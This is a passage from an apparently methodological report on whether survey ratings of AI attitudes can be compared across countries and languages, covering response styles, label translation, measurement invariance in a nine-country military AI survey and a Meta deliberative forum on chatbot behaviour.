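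Country was the largest effect in the analysis of the raw ratings, with an $F$ statistic of 436. Z-scoring each person's ratings reduced it to 0.002. Spanio and colleagues attribute most of the raw gap between countries to scale use, although they note in their methods that z-scoring removes differences in level by design. The z-scored result cannot support that attribution, because z-scoring, like centring, sets every country's mean to zero. The effect would also have vanished if Japanese listeners had really heard more taste and emotion in the music. Scale use is still a plausible explanation, because Japanese listeners avoided the end points in the raw ratings.

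Differences between one person's ratings can still be tested after z-scoring. If listener $i$ rates a clip $x_{ij}$ for bitterness and $x_{ik}$ for sourness, the gap becomes $(x_{ij}-x_{ik})/s_i$, because the listener's mean cancels out. An analyst can therefore test for an interaction between country and descriptor, such as a gap that is positive in Argentina and negative in Italy. This interaction explained 2.6% of the otherwise unexplained variance before z-scoring and 2.8% after. The three-way interaction, in which the pattern of descriptors across the four prompts differs by country, went from 1.6% to 1.8%.

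These interactions are small, but some have a clear meaning. Italian listeners tended to hear rough-sounding clips as sour, and roughness had a correlation of 0.36 with sourness but only 0.07 with bitterness. In Argentina the correlations were 0.07 for sourness and 0.40 for bitterness, and in Japan both were about 0.3. No individual offset or stretch could produce this switch between Italy and Argentina. Other differences between the samples might have contributed, though, since the average age was 27 in Japan and 42 in Argentina, and each group read its own translation of the taste words.

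If Japanese listeners really heard weaker contrasts between the clips, z-scoring would hide that, just as it hid Ben's milder opinions in the previous section.

The participants also compared clips from the fine-tuned model with clips from the original one on a slider from 0 to 10, where 5 was neutral and higher scores favoured the fine-tuned model. The median was 5.6 in Argentina, 5.2 in Italy and 5.0 in Japan. The Japanese estimate was slightly on the side of the original model, but too close to neutral to count as a preference. A habit of staying near the middle can pull scores towards 5, so the study could have missed a weak preference in Japan. But the habit would not move scores to the other side of 5, so the slider can show, without normalization, which model people in each country preferred. It is harder to tell whether Argentines preferred the fine-tuned model more strongly than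 Italians did, because the scores also depend on how far people in each country tend to move a slider.

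## Translating the words on the scale

Ratings can also differ between countries because the questionnaires use different words. Researchers call the words attached to a point on a scale its verbal anchor, or label. Someone translating "strongly agree" into French can choose the literal "fortement d'accord" or the more idiomatic "tout à fait d'accord". The same labels usually apply to every statement in a questionnaire, so a poor choice can affect all the answers, much as a response style does.

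### Familiar words and end-point answers

Survey researchers have mostly worried about how strong a label sounds. If "completely agree" sounds stronger than "strongly agree", fewer people should choose it. In *The Effect of Familiarity with the Response Category Labels on Item Response*, Weijters, Geuens and Baumgartner (2013) tested this against the idea that people choose a label more often if it is a common phrase in daily life.

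The researchers needed two labels for which the two ideas predict opposite results, and found them in Dutch. On scales from 0 to 10, Dutch speakers rated "volledig eens" ("completely agree") at 9.6 for strength and 8.6 for familiarity, and "sterk eens" ("strongly agree") at 7.9 and 3.6. The researchers then had 218 Dutch speakers rate 16 unrelated statements, such as "I often give compliments to others", on a scale whose two ends were both labeled with one of these wordings, chosen at random. People who saw the stronger but more familiar "completely" version chose an end point 4.4 times on average, compared with 3.1 times for those who saw the "strongly" version.

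The wording also changed how answers related to age. Older people agreed more strongly that they try to avoid food high in cholesterol, but agreement rose by 0.034 scale points per year of age with the familiar wording and by 0.015 with the unfamiliar one. If the two groups had been countries, a researcher might have concluded that age matters about twice as much in one of them.

A second experiment tested six end labels per language on 982 people, who were English speakers in the United States, Britain and Canada or French speakers in France and Canada. A label's familiarity predicted the number of end-point answers, with a standardized coefficient of 0.38, while its strength and the region had no significant effect. But familiarity explained only 14% of the variation among the 30 combinations of label and region. In France, the most familiar label, "tout à fait", produced 3.4 end-point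 answers and "fortement" produced 2.0, as familiarity would predict. "Tout à fait" was also the most familiar label in French-speaking Canada, but there it produced slightly fewer end-point answers than "fortement". With about 33 people per combination, some of these exceptions are probably due to chance.

For the third study, Weijters and colleagues used an existing survey of 13,520 people in 17 European regions, each a combination of country and language. They estimated how familiar the end labels were by dividing their search-engine hits by those for plain "agree" and "disagree", then taking the logarithm. The last column shows the ratio of end-point answers to answers in the categories next to the ends.

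| Region | Label for strongest agreement | Familiarity | End-point answers per neighbouring answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| France | Tout à fait d'accord | −0.34 | 0.87 |
| Belgium, French | Tout à fait d'accord | −0.38 | 0.68 |
| Belgium, Dutch | Volledig eens | −7.13 | 0.44 |
| Netherlands | Volledig eens | −6.23 | 0.36 |
| Britain | Strongly agree | −5.13 | 0.44 |
| Poland | Zdecydowanie zgadzam się | −5.15 | 0.68 |
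| Romania | Sunt complet de acord | −5.16 | 0.75 |
| Slovakia | Veľmi súhlasím | −7.16 | 0.30 |

Across the 17 regions, familiarity correlated at 0.68 with the logarithm of end-point answers. This correlation depends heavily on the two Dutch-speaking regions and Slovakia, and falls to about 0.26 without them. Dutch speakers had rated "volledig eens" as very familiar, yet it gets one of the lowest scores here, probably because "eens" also means "once" and so appears on a huge number of unrelated pages. Britain, Poland and Romania have nearly equal familiarity scores but clearly different numbers of end-point answers. The randomized Dutch experiment is the best evidence that wording matters, but the European data cannot show how much of the difference between countries wording explains.

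Weijters and colleagues attribute the effect to ease of processing. People recognize common phrases faster, and other research finds that they tend to judge easily processed statements as truer and more likeable. In a separate test, Dutch-speaking students identified "volledig eens" as an end label in 0.67 seconds and "sterk eens" in 1.01 seconds. The studies did not test whether this ease leads people to choose a label.

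### Measuring the strength of a label

A more direct check is to ask people how strong each label is. Tom Smith's *Methods for Assessing and Calibrating Response Scales Across Countries and Languages* (2004) describes surveys in which 117 Americans, 221 Germans and 405 Japanese rated labels from 0 (total disagreement) to 20 (total agreement). The American averages were 18.8 for "strongly agree", 16.1 for "agree", 9.9 for "neither agree nor disagree", 3.5 for "disagree" and 1.5 for "strongly disagree". The step from the middle label to "agree" is more than twice as large as the step from "agree" to "strongly agree". But replacing the usual codes of 1 to 5 with these values barely changed the correlations in two international surveys.

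Smith, Mohler, Harkness and Onodera (2005), in the article version, call the match between the countries' scales "close, but not perfect". The plain German word for "agree", "stimme zu", averaged about 17.5, more than a point above the English word. Mohler, Smith and Harkness (1998), in *Respondents' ratings of expressions from response scales*, give 19.05 for the same phrase, but this must be an error, because they also report a median of 18, and on a scale that ends at 20 the mean cannot then exceed 19. Japanese respondents rated the strongest agreement and disagreement labels as less extreme than Americans rated theirs. Translation was also difficult. Two bilingual translators worked independently on about 50 terms and produced the same Japanese wording for only one.

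People also differ in how they use a scale from 0 to 20, so these ratings have the same problem they are supposed to solve. Mohler and colleagues cannot tell whether the German words are stronger or Germans give more extreme ratings. Labels may also mean something different in isolation than on a scale. When Americans rated seven labels in a jumbled order, 37% gave them consistently rising scores, compared with 72% when the labels came in ascending order. People infer part of a label's meaning from its position, which may reduce the effect of wording in a real questionnaire.

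### A stronger word for "agree"

Suppose two countries hold identical opinions, and everyone chooses the label closest to their own view. The labels have the American values in both countries, except that the second country's word for "agree" has a value of 17.5. The boundary between the middle category and "agree" lies halfway between the two labels, so it is 13.0 in the first country and 13.7 in the second.

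Two countries each have 100 people, with the same views on the statement that AI will improve medicine: 40 people are at 16, 20 are at 13.4 and 40 are at 8. In the first country, the people at 16 and 13.4 agree, which makes 60%. In the second, the people at 13.4 choose "neither agree nor disagree", so only 40% agree.

Centring each person's scores fixes only part of this problem. Suppose one of the people at 13.4 also rates three other statements, and their views of those are 16, 10 and 4.

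| | Medicine | Second statement | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First country, raw | 4 | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Second country, raw | 3 | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| First country, centred | 0.75 | 0.75 | −0.25 | −1.25 |
| Second country, centred | 0 | 1 | 0 | −1 |

Centring shrinks the false gap on medicine from 1 to 0.75, but it creates false gaps of 0.25 in the opposite direction on the other three statements. If scores shift by one point on only one of $k$ statements, centring leaves a gap of $1-1/k$ on that statement and creates gaps of $-1/k$ on the rest. It removes the error completely only if the new label moves all of a person's scores by the same amount. Centred scores also have no "agree" category, so they cannot be used to calculate a corrected percentage.

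Combining "agree" and "strongly agree" into one percentage protects against differences in the end label, since anyone who moves between the two still counts as agreeing. Tom Smith suggests combining categories on each side of a clear midpoint for this reason. But the combined percentage still depends on the boundary between "agree" and the middle category, which the German word for "agree" may shift. Smith also leaves open whether people choose the nearest label, so the example shows how the error can arise, but its size in real surveys may differ.

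### Back-translation, bilinguals and numbers

The usual check is back-translation, in which a second translator translates the text back into the original language. This can catch changes of meaning, but it can easily miss an awkward literal translation. "Fortement d'accord" translates directly back to "strongly agree", although French speakers rated it among the less familiar of the six labels. A translation agency had also back-translated the labels in the survey of 17 regions.

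Weijters and colleagues therefore recommend choosing pairs of labels with similar scores from search-engine hits. In their example, this method selects "strongly" for Britain and "fortement" for France. Search counts are easy to collect, but they are not a substitute for asking speakers. When people compared the labels, "strongly agree" scored 0.85 for familiarity in Britain, while "fortement d'accord" scored only 0.15 in France.

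Harkness, Dorer and Mohler (2016), in *Assessment*, consider it necessary to check both the quality of a translation and how the translated question performs in a questionnaire. Villar (2009), in *Agreement Answer Scale Design for Multilingual Surveys*, found that the wording of agreement scales changed in translation even in two large projects, the World Values Survey and the European Social Survey.

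Researchers can test how a translated scale performs by randomly assigning bilingual people to one language version. The two groups should hold the same opinions on average, so a reliable difference between their answers must come from the language of the questionnaire. That difference could come from the wording of the statements rather than the labels. Bilingual people may also react differently from people who speak only one of the languages. Weijters and colleagues cite research in which people reported stronger emotions in a second language because its emotional labels felt weaker to them. They note that this effect appears only for emotional reactions, so it may not apply to opinions about AI policy.

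Another option is a numbered scale with words only at the ends. This leaves fewer labels to translate, but those are the labels whose familiarity has been shown to matter. Numbers also have associations, and Mohler and colleagues mention lucky and unlucky numbers and school grades. Tom Smith lists whether such scales are more comparable across languages as a question for further research. Google researchers tried using faces instead of words in *Scaling the smileys* (2020), which asked people in six countries what five smiley faces meant on a scale from 0 to 100. Faces suit satisfaction ratings, but it is hard to draw one that means "agree" without explaining it in words.

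### What multilingual AI studies disclose

Recent multilingual studies of AI give little detail about their rating labels. In *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes on Engagement*, Schimmelpfennig, Diaz and colleagues (2025) had 1,100 people in ten countries chat with GPT-4o for about four minutes, then rate it from 1, "completely machine-like", to 5, "completely humanlike". The average was 3.98 across Indonesia, Mexico, India, Nigeria, Egypt and Brazil, but 3.29 across the United States, Germany, Japan and South Korea. People answered in their own country's survey language. Testers from every country tried the chatbot beforehand, but the article prints the labels only in English and describes no check that "completely" or "somewhat" is equally strong in the other languages.

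Translation cannot explain the whole pattern, because Nigerians and Americans both answered in English, yet Nigerians still fall in the higher group. Response style could also contribute. Schimmelpfennig and colleagues adjusted message length for language, using range normalization within each country, but made no such adjustment before comparing countries' ratings.

Their second study, with 2,400 people in six countries, is less vulnerable to differences in translation. It randomly assigned people to more or less humanlike versions of the chatbot and compared them within each country. Everyone in a country read the same labels, so a stronger word for "completely" could change the size of an effect but would not by itself create one. One measure of trust used no verbal labels. Participants decided how many of 100 points to entrust to the chatbot.

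van Liemt, Shelby and colleagues (2026), in *Cultural Perspectives and Expectations for Generative AI*, disclose somewhat more about their survey of 5,629 people in 13 countries. They wrote it in English, translated it for nine countries and used English in India and Nigeria to reduce technological barriers. Four experts reviewed the questions, and a pilot with 287 people tested comprehension and cultural appropriateness. Their account of the translation doesn't say how they checked the labels, which matters for the five-point ratings of how sensitive a topic is for AI to depict. Several other questions avoid degree labels altogether. For example, people picked the three social identities most important to their culture, and 48% included religion or tradition. The names of the identities still need good translations, but no one has to judge how strong "very" is.

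The Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, runs the Global Dialogues, in which about 1,000 people from more than 70 countries discuss AI and answer questions about it. Banks (2025), in *How the Collective Intelligence Project is democratizing AI development*, a case study published by the company that recruits the participants, says that the team uses automated translation and human adaptation to produce versions in seven languages. A pilot with 20 people checked timing, question flow and technical integration. With about three people per language, the pilot was far too small to detect differences in how strong the translated labels sound, and the case study does not include those labels.

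The Collective Intelligence Project's *Democracy and AI* reports that 58% of participants agreed that AI could make better decisions on their behalf than local elected representatives. This figure pools answers that used different words for "agree", and a modest shift in one widely used language could move it by several points. Only 28% agreed that an AI system should override established rules if it calculates a better outcome, and the conclusion that most people did not agree with this is safer. The Collective Intelligence Project's *Global Dialogues* plans to repeat some questions in every round. Changes over time within one language are easier to interpret than differences between languages, provided the team keeps the translated wording fixed.

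*StereoTales* (Le Jeune, Duchesne and colleagues, 2026) avoided translating the labels by using raters from one country. Native speakers translated the prompts for AI-written stories into ten languages, but 247 people in Britain judged whether associations in the stories were harmful stereotypes, using the same scale from "Strongly disagree" to "Strongly agree". The ratings are therefore comparable across the ten languages, but they record only what raters in Britain consider harmful.

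## Nine countries rate military AI: testing whether scores can be compared

A translator may choose a stronger word in one question than in another, and the same question may bring different things to mind in different countries. When a survey asks several questions about one attitude, researchers can look for such problems by testing for measurement invariance, meaning that the questions measure the same thing in the same way in every group.

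In *Beyond Killer Robots*, Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch (2026) ran this test on opinions about military AI. The polling firm Ipsos surveyed 1,000 internet users in each of nine countries: the United States, the United Kingdom, Germany, France, Italy, Spain, Finland, China and Taiwan. Respondents rated six military uses of AI from 1, "not at all appropriate", to 7, "completely appropriate". Three uses are non-lethal: finding supply routes in satellite images, recommending evacuation routes and controlling drones that disrupt enemy communications. The other three involve lethal force: identifying targets for air strikes, suggesting attack options during combat and running a defence system that destroys enemy units without human intervention. Ipsos translated the German questionnaire into English, then from English into the other languages. The label for 7 means "completely suitable" in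 the Taiwanese version but "extremely appropriate" in the mainland Chinese one.

### Three levels of test

The test treats each answer as a sign of an underlying attitude, in this case support for military AI. For person $i$ in country $g$ answering question $j$,

$$x_{ij} = \nu_{jg} + \lambda_{jg}\,\eta_i + e_{ij}$$

or in words, answer = intercept + loading × attitude + error. The intercept $\nu_{jg}$ is the average answer of people whose attitude $\eta_i$ is 0, and the loading $\lambda_{jg}$ is how many points the answer rises for each unit of attitude. The formula looks like the earlier one with offset and stretch, but those belonged to a rater, whereas intercepts and loadings belong to a question in a particular country. Attitudes have no natural unit, so the analyst has to choose one, for example by setting the average to 0 and the standard deviation to 1 in one country.

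The analyst then fits the model to all countries at once and adds restrictions step by step.

| Level | What must be equal in every country | What it permits |
|---|---|---|
| Configural | Which questions belong to which attitude | No comparison of numbers |
| Metric | Also the loadings | Comparing how the attitude relates to other variables |
| Scalar | Also the intercepts | Comparing average attitudes |

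If a question had a loading of 1 in one country and 0.5 in another, the same difference in attitude would move answers half as far in the second country. A weak link there between support for military AI and, say, hawkishness might then come from the question. Equal loadings rule out that explanation, but they don't show whether the countries' averages can be compared.

Jungherr and colleagues used the comparative fit index (CFI) to measure how well each version fits the data. The CFI is 1 for a perfect fit and 0 for a model no better than assuming that the questions are unrelated. They followed a common rule from a 2007 article by Chen and counted a drop of more than 0.010 from one level to the next as a meaningful loss of fit. They ran the tests once assuming a single attitude behind all six questions, and once assuming separate attitudes to non-lethal and lethal uses.

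| Level | CFI, one attitude | Change | CFI, two attitudes | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same structure | 0.982 | | 0.987 | |
| Equal loadings | 0.980 | −0.002 | 0.986 | −0.001 |
| Equal intercepts | 0.965 | −0.015 | 0.977 | −0.009 |

Equal loadings held in both the one-attitude and two-attitude versions. Equal intercepts (scalar invariance) failed with one attitude and narrowly passed with two. The article's main text says that scalar invariance "holds" for two attitudes, but the supplement calls the result borderline and advises treating the country averages as approximate. The supplement's wording is better because the two attitudes correlate at 0.96, which makes the two versions nearly identical even though only one passes the test.

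The article doesn't report which intercepts differ, but its averages for each question suggest that the one for the fully autonomous weapon does. British respondents rated this weapon 0.88 points below the average of the other five uses, and Germans rated it 0.86 below. The gap was 0.48 in China and 0.29 in Taiwan. If the intercepts were equal and the loadings similar, the gap would be roughly the same everywhere. Splitting the attitude in two helps because each country can then have a separate average for lethal uses.

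The test may have failed because people in Taiwan object less to autonomous weapons than Europeans do, relative to how they feel about other military AI, and not because the questionnaire is faulty. In that case, the failure reflects a real difference in opinion that a single average for each country leaves out.

### How one question creates a false gap

Suppose two countries both have an average attitude of 2, and every loading is 1. Every intercept is 3 except the first country's intercept for the autonomous weapon, which is 2.

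| | Each of the other five uses | Autonomous weapon | Average of all six |
|---|---|---|---|
| First country | 5 | 4 | 4.83 |
| Second country | 5 | 5 | 5.00 |

The second country appears 0.17 points more supportive, although the two countries' attitudes are identical. That difference is larger than the real survey's gap between France (4.97) and Germany (4.83), and over three times the gap between the United States (4.88) and Germany. Germans rated two of the six uses higher than Americans did and the other four lower, so which country comes out ahead depends on the choice of questions. The gap between China (5.39) and Britain (4.61) depends less on that choice, because Chinese respondents rated all six uses higher, by between 0.42 and 1.09 points.

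The unequal intercept does not distort comparisons within a country. In both invented countries, a person who is one unit more supportive still scores one point higher. Most of the main results in Jungherr and colleagues compare people within a country. For example, a person who rates the benefits of AI one point higher scores 0.45 points higher on support for military AI, other things being equal.

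One common repair for unequal intercepts is partial invariance. Analysts let the intercepts of the suspect questions differ between countries, keep the others equal, and estimate average attitudes from this looser model. In the example, letting the intercept for the autonomous weapon differ would correctly show equal attitudes.

Searching for suspect questions one at a time is impractical with many countries, so Asparouhov and Muthén proposed the alignment method in 2014. It starts from a model that has the same structure in every country but lets loadings and intercepts differ. This model fits equally well whatever average attitude the analyst assigns to a country, because the intercepts can adjust. The method therefore chooses the averages and spreads of attitude that make the loadings and intercepts as similar as possible across countries. It penalizes each remaining difference by roughly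 the square root of its size, so one large difference adds less to the total penalty than many small ones.

In the example, if we assume equal attitudes, one intercept differs by 1 and the penalty is 1. If we assume the second country is 0.17 more supportive, matching the raw averages, five intercepts differ by 0.17 and one by 0.83, and the penalty is about 2.95. Equal attitudes give the lower penalty, so they are the alignment solution. With squared differences instead of square roots, the penalties would be 1 and 0.83, and the solution would be the false gap.

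Both repairs assume that most questions work the same way everywhere. If the question about the autonomous weapon were the only one that worked properly and the other five were all shifted by the same amount, alignment would still treat the five as correct. Jungherr and colleagues do not report trying either repair.

### What a passed test leaves open

A country can pass the scalar test even if its people have a different offset. Suppose everyone in one country adds half a point to every answer. All six intercepts rise by 0.5, but with loadings of 1 the model fits just as well with unchanged intercepts and an average attitude 0.5 higher, so the test can't separate the offset from opinion. China's higher ratings on all six questions could therefore reflect more support, a habit of choosing high numbers or a weaker label at the top of the scale, and no invariance test on these six questions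 can distinguish between these explanations. Questions worded against military AI would have helped to reveal such a habit.

Offset also affects the conclusion that people in all nine countries lean towards accepting military AI, because that conclusion is based on comparing average ratings with the middle of the scale. Jungherr and colleagues give the midpoint as 3.5, but on a scale from 1 to 7 it is 4. Only the British average for the autonomous weapon, 3.89, is below 4.

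A difference in stretch is easier to detect. If people in one country spread their answers less widely, all the loadings shrink in proportion, which appears in the model as a narrower range of attitudes. But the gaps between popular and unpopular uses also shrink, and this can make the scalar test fail. Taiwanese answers do vary less than German ones, with an average standard deviation of 1.25 on the first five questions, compared with 1.68 in Germany. Shrinking the German gap of 0.86 for the autonomous weapon in the same proportion gives 0.64, still far above Taiwan's 0.29, so a narrower stretch would explain less than half of the difference.

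Equal loadings also don't remove response styles from correlations. Contrary to their expectations, Jungherr and colleagues found that people who see more risks in AI are more supportive of military AI, and so are people with more confidence in the international order. They suggest, among other explanations, that people who fear AI may want their own country to have it before its rivals do. But people who tend to choose high numbers would also produce both results, because respondents rated all these topics from 1 to 7 and no question about AI's risks or the international order was reversed. Ipsos excluded 1,388 respondents for rushing or giving the same answer throughout, but this removes only the most obvious cases.

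The averages also leave out people who gave no rating. In France, 28.5% of respondents said they could not assess any of the six uses, compared with 6.6% in China. People who reject lethal autonomy on principle were more likely to be left out, so the French average may omit more sceptics than the Chinese one.

### The dispute over whether failure matters

Scales of political and social values often fail these tests. In *Is measurement invariance just a nonsense?*, Rudnev (2016) recalls trying to test an index of self-expression values from the World Values Survey, with so much non-invariance that his models did not converge. Welzel, who defends such indexes, replied in *Christian Welzel addresses my criticism*, which Rudnev (2016) published. Welzel objects that scholars who insist on internal coherence discard indexes with strong "external linkages", meaning that they correlate as expected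 with other variables.

Welzel, Brunkert and colleagues (2023), in *Non-invariance?*, later argued that tests fail mainly because of arithmetic that applies in every culture. When a scale has fixed ends and countries differ in their averages, the correlations between questions must differ too. Suppose that in one country 50% of people say yes to one question and 60% say yes to another, while in a second country the figures are 50% and 90%. Suppose also that in both countries everyone who says yes to the first question says yes to the second, which is the strongest link possible. The correlation is then 0.82 in the first country but only 0.33 in the second, even if people in both understand the questions identically.

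Meuleman, Żółtak, Muthén and colleagues (2023) reply in *Why Measurement Invariance is Important in Comparative Research* that factor models for ordered categories deal with this. These models use thresholds like those described earlier to estimate the correlation between the underlying attitudes. For the two questions above, that correlation is perfect in both countries.

The two sides also disagree about how survey answers relate to the value being measured. The factor model is reflective, meaning that it assumes one attitude causes all the answers. Welzel and colleagues treat values as formative, meaning that the answers together define the value, much as income, education and occupation define social position. The parts of a formative index need not correlate, and invariance tests reveal little about it. Meuleman and colleagues respond that the theoretical argument for this view is insufficient,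 and that Welzel and colleagues don't discuss how it makes a scale harder to validate.

The six military uses could reasonably form such an index, a tally of what people would allow the military to do with AI. Taiwan's high rating for autonomous weapons would then add to its total. But a formative index still includes every offset and mistranslated label, and dropping the factor model removes a way to find some of them.

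Expected correlations with other variables don't establish that scores can be compared either. *Evidence of Validity Does not Rule out Systematic Bias* agrees that factor models can mislead when applied to unsuitable data, but it uses simulations and earlier research on response styles to show that biased scales can also produce the expected correlations. The study of conscientiousness described earlier may be an example, since extreme responding could have produced much of the link between conscientiousness and national poverty, and a researcher who expected that link would take it as confirmation.

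Welzel, Kruse and Brunkert (2023), in *Against the Mainstream*, stand by their claim and offer a mathematical proof that differences in group averages on scales with fixed ends produce non-invariance. This is a good reason not to treat every failed test as evidence that people understood the questions differently, but it doesn't make the averages trustworthy, since the ends of a scale can distort those too. The argument also fits the military AI survey poorly, because unequal correlations should mainly disturb the loadings, which were equal, and the highest average for any question was 5.52, well below the maximum of 7.

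The dispute also affects research that compares the values of language models with those of people. Many such studies use the World Values Survey. Wightman, Bied and De Bie (2026), in *People Are Not Just Their Countries*, cite research by Alemán and Woods showing that its value scales lack even configural and metric invariance outside advanced post-industrial democracies. They use the European Social Survey instead, mainly because they consider the World Values Survey overused as a benchmark and think language models have probably memorized its questions and results. They also cite earlier studies that found better evidence of equal loadings for the European survey's portrait questions. But they score a model by how close its answer to each question is to a person's, and equal loadings do not make raw answers comparable. If a model tends to answer near the middle of a scale, people in countries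 where midpoint responding is common will appear to share its values.

### Why internal consistency is no substitute

Many studies report only internal consistency, usually as Cronbach's alpha, which is high when the answers to a set of questions correlate strongly. For $k$ questions with equal variances and an average correlation of $r$,

$$\alpha = \frac{k\,r}{1+(k-1)\,r}$$

Six questions with an average correlation of 0.6 give an alpha of 0.90. Adding a point to everyone's answer to one question doesn't change any of the correlations, so alpha stays the same. The two invented countries with the false gap of 0.17 could therefore have identical alphas. In the real survey, the questions on support for military AI had alphas ranging from 0.82 in China to 0.92 in Italy. Researchers usually consider values in that range good, but the intercepts still differed.

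A low alpha can still indicate a problem within a country. Jungherr and colleagues also averaged people's trust in the United States, China and Russia into one score. In China, alpha for this score was only 0.30, so the three answers were weakly related and their average is hard to interpret. The article reports invariance tests only for support for military AI, but comparing average optimism about AI across countries requires equal intercepts for the optimism questions too. This weakens its conclusion that differences in attitudes such as optimism account for 48% of the variance in support between countries.

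Carroll, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *The User-first Approach to AI Ethics*, report even less about their attitude scales. They surveyed 829 people in the United States, China, Germany and Australia, with four questions on attitudes to AI and three on knowledge of it. They give alphas of 0.839 and 0.895 for the whole sample, but none by country, and they report no invariance test. Neither scale helped to predict which ethical principles people prefer, but differences in scale use between the countries could have hidden a weak relationship.

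Carroll and colleagues' main results come from choices rather than ratings. Participants chose between two AI systems, each described by four of 11 ethical principles, and repeated this 11 times. As with the forced-choice personality test, acquiescence is not a problem. But the coefficients combine how much people care about a principle with how consistently they choose. Privacy had a coefficient of 0.372 in Australia and 0.076 in China, and most of the other principles also had smaller coefficients in China. Chinese participants may care less about these principles, or may have answered more erratically. They also came from a different recruitment platform. Carroll and colleagues' own test shows that the countries differ, but not how much of the difference comes from preferences. The same doubt applies to the largest group they identify, the 47% of participants they call "ethically disengaged",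 because people who clicked at random would also end up in it. Chinese participants were more likely to belong to this group.

The order of the principles within a country is more informative, because erratic answers shrink all the coefficients in the same proportion. Privacy came first in Australia and Germany but fifth in China, behind fairness, transparency, responsibility and trust. This suggests that priorities really differ, but the exact order in China is uncertain because the coefficients there have standard errors of about 0.033.

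### When there is only one question

*Conditional Values* (Flanders and Nungsari, 2026) analysed provisional World Values Survey data on 40,960 people in 24 countries. It measured attitudes to AI with a single question, whether AI is good or bad for humanity. Among those with an opinion, 65.7% were favourable in a group of four countries (Bangladesh, Egypt, Indonesia and Morocco), compared with 61.0% in a group of ten mostly richer countries that includes Japan, Sweden and the United States.

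Nobody can test a single question for measurement invariance, because one average attitude per country can always explain one average answer. With six questions and equal intercepts, the data can show that one average attitude per country fails to explain the six average answers. With only one question, if the translated word for "good" were milder in one language, more people would choose it, and the result would look exactly like greater enthusiasm for AI.

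Flanders and Nungsari list equivalence across languages as untested. They repeated their analysis with only the background questions that had enough answers in all 24 countries, and again with only the 16 countries where fieldwork began in 2024. Their main findings changed little, but they state that these checks "do not establish translation invariance". The answer options also worked differently between countries. Respondents could say that they had not heard of AI, but the data for Morocco and Singapore contain no such answers, which may reflect the questionnaire more than public awareness.

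Their strongest finding avoids most of these problems because it concerns differences within countries. People who think that science and technology make the world better are more likely to call AI good for humanity, and this belief was among the leading predictors in every country. For some of their models, they also centred answers on each country's average, which removes any offset shared by people in that country. But they divided by the same standard deviation for every country, so differences in how widely people in each country spread their answers remain.

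Researchers need information beyond the answers to a single question to check whether its rating levels can be compared across countries. They can use anchoring vignettes, for example, or compare how bilingual people answer different language versions. Deliberative polls on AI have the same limitation when participants rate each policy proposal with only one question.

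## The 2023 Meta forum: comparing ratings from Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States

Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, runs deliberative polls on AI with Stanford University's Deliberative Democracy Lab. In these polls, which Meta calls Community Forums, a sample of the public answers a survey, studies and discusses the issues, and then answers the survey again. Meta says the results inform its decisions about products and policies.

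The October 2023 forum was about how AI chatbots should behave towards their users. *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* (Chang, Ciesla and colleagues, 2024) reports the ratings of 1,545 participants: 336 in Brazil, 402 in Germany, 414 in Spain and 393 in the United States. The polling firm YouGov first surveyed about 4,000 people in each country from its online panels. A third of them were interested in joining, and 39% of those then invited took part. YouGov weighted the results to match each country's population on characteristics such as age, gender and education. But people willing to spend a weekend discussing chatbots may have unusual opinions about them, and weighting cannot fully correct for this.

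Participants rated most proposals from 0 (strongly oppose) through 5 (in the middle) to 10 (strongly support), or answered "do not know". Participants in each country deliberated in that country's language. Chang and colleagues recruited the four samples separately and advise readers to treat the forum as four independent deliberations, but they also compare the countries on many proposals.

### Brazil's higher average

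The table of ratings before deliberation has 36 rows. One covers how often a chatbot should tell users that it is a chatbot, and another covers where people place themselves between two proposals. The other 34 are proposals that people could support or oppose. Their average rating is 6.48 in Brazil, 5.79 in Germany, 5.83 in Spain and 5.89 in the United States. These averages, and the sums and centred scores below, were calculated for this report from the published country means. Brazil has the highest rating on 24 of the 34 proposals and the lowest on three.

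Harzing found more acquiescence in most of Latin America and in Southern Europe than further north. This difference could explain Brazil's average, but it does not explain why Spain's is almost the same as Germany's.

Brazilians may also like chatbots more. Before deliberation, 77.6% of the Brazilian participants thought AI had a positive impact, compared with 65.8% in Spain, 56.4% in Germany and 49.8% in the United States. The same habit of agreeing could have raised the Brazilian figure, but the Brazilian participants also reported using chatbots the most, and the German participants the least.

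### What centring changes

The table shows four of the proposals before and after centring on each country's average over all 34.

| Proposal | Version | Brazil | Germany | Spain | United States |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Informed users may use chatbots in any way, including for romance | Raw | 4.63 | 3.77 | 4.11 | 4.40 |
| | Centred | −1.85 | −2.02 | −1.72 | −1.49 |
| Users should control how predictable a chatbot is | Raw | 7.28 | 6.97 | 6.91 | 7.03 |
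| | Centred | 0.80 | 1.18 | 1.08 | 1.14 |
| Chatbots should use data such as online activity to personalize interactions | Raw | 7.01 | 4.04 | 5.74 | 5.18 |
| | Centred | 0.53 | −1.75 | −0.09 | −0.71 |
| Chatbots should prioritize standardized responses that don't rely on user data | Raw | 6.16 | 5.82 | 6.12 | 6.65 |
| | Centred | −0.32 | 0.03 | 0.29 | 0.76 |

After centring, Brazil drops from most permissive to third of the four countries on romantic use, behind the United States and Spain. It drops from first to last on user control of predictability, but its lead on personalization is large enough to keep it first. Across all 34 proposals, centring reduces Brazil's first places from 24 to 11 and raises its last places from three to 13.

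Centred scores also don't show whether people support a proposal. In Brazil, 51.0% favoured standardized responses and 26.9% opposed them, yet the centred score is negative because Brazilians rated most other proposals higher. The raw ratings of romantic use are all below 5, which suggests people in every country lean against it. If acquiescence raised the Brazilian rating of 4.63, Brazilians oppose romantic use more than that rating suggests, so the conclusion would still hold.

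Correcting for spread as well changes the order again. The German averages range from 2.76 to 8.23, while the Brazilian ones range only from 3.94 to 8.09. Dividing each centred score by the standard deviation of the country's 34 averages gives romantic use a score of −1.44 in Germany, −1.50 in Spain, −1.56 in the United States and −1.80 in Brazil, which is the reverse of the raw order. This correction is hard to justify, because a country's averages spread out both when its people agree on which proposals are good and when each person uses more of the scale.

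The result of centring also depends on which proposals the organizers happened to include. Most of the 34 would let chatbots or users do something, or recommend a source of information. Six would restrict a chatbot's topics or manner:

- staying in character if it has an entertaining personality
- staying on task if it has one
- offering friendly companionship only
- being predictable if its main purpose is information
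- being predictable and inoffensive by default
- prioritizing standardized responses

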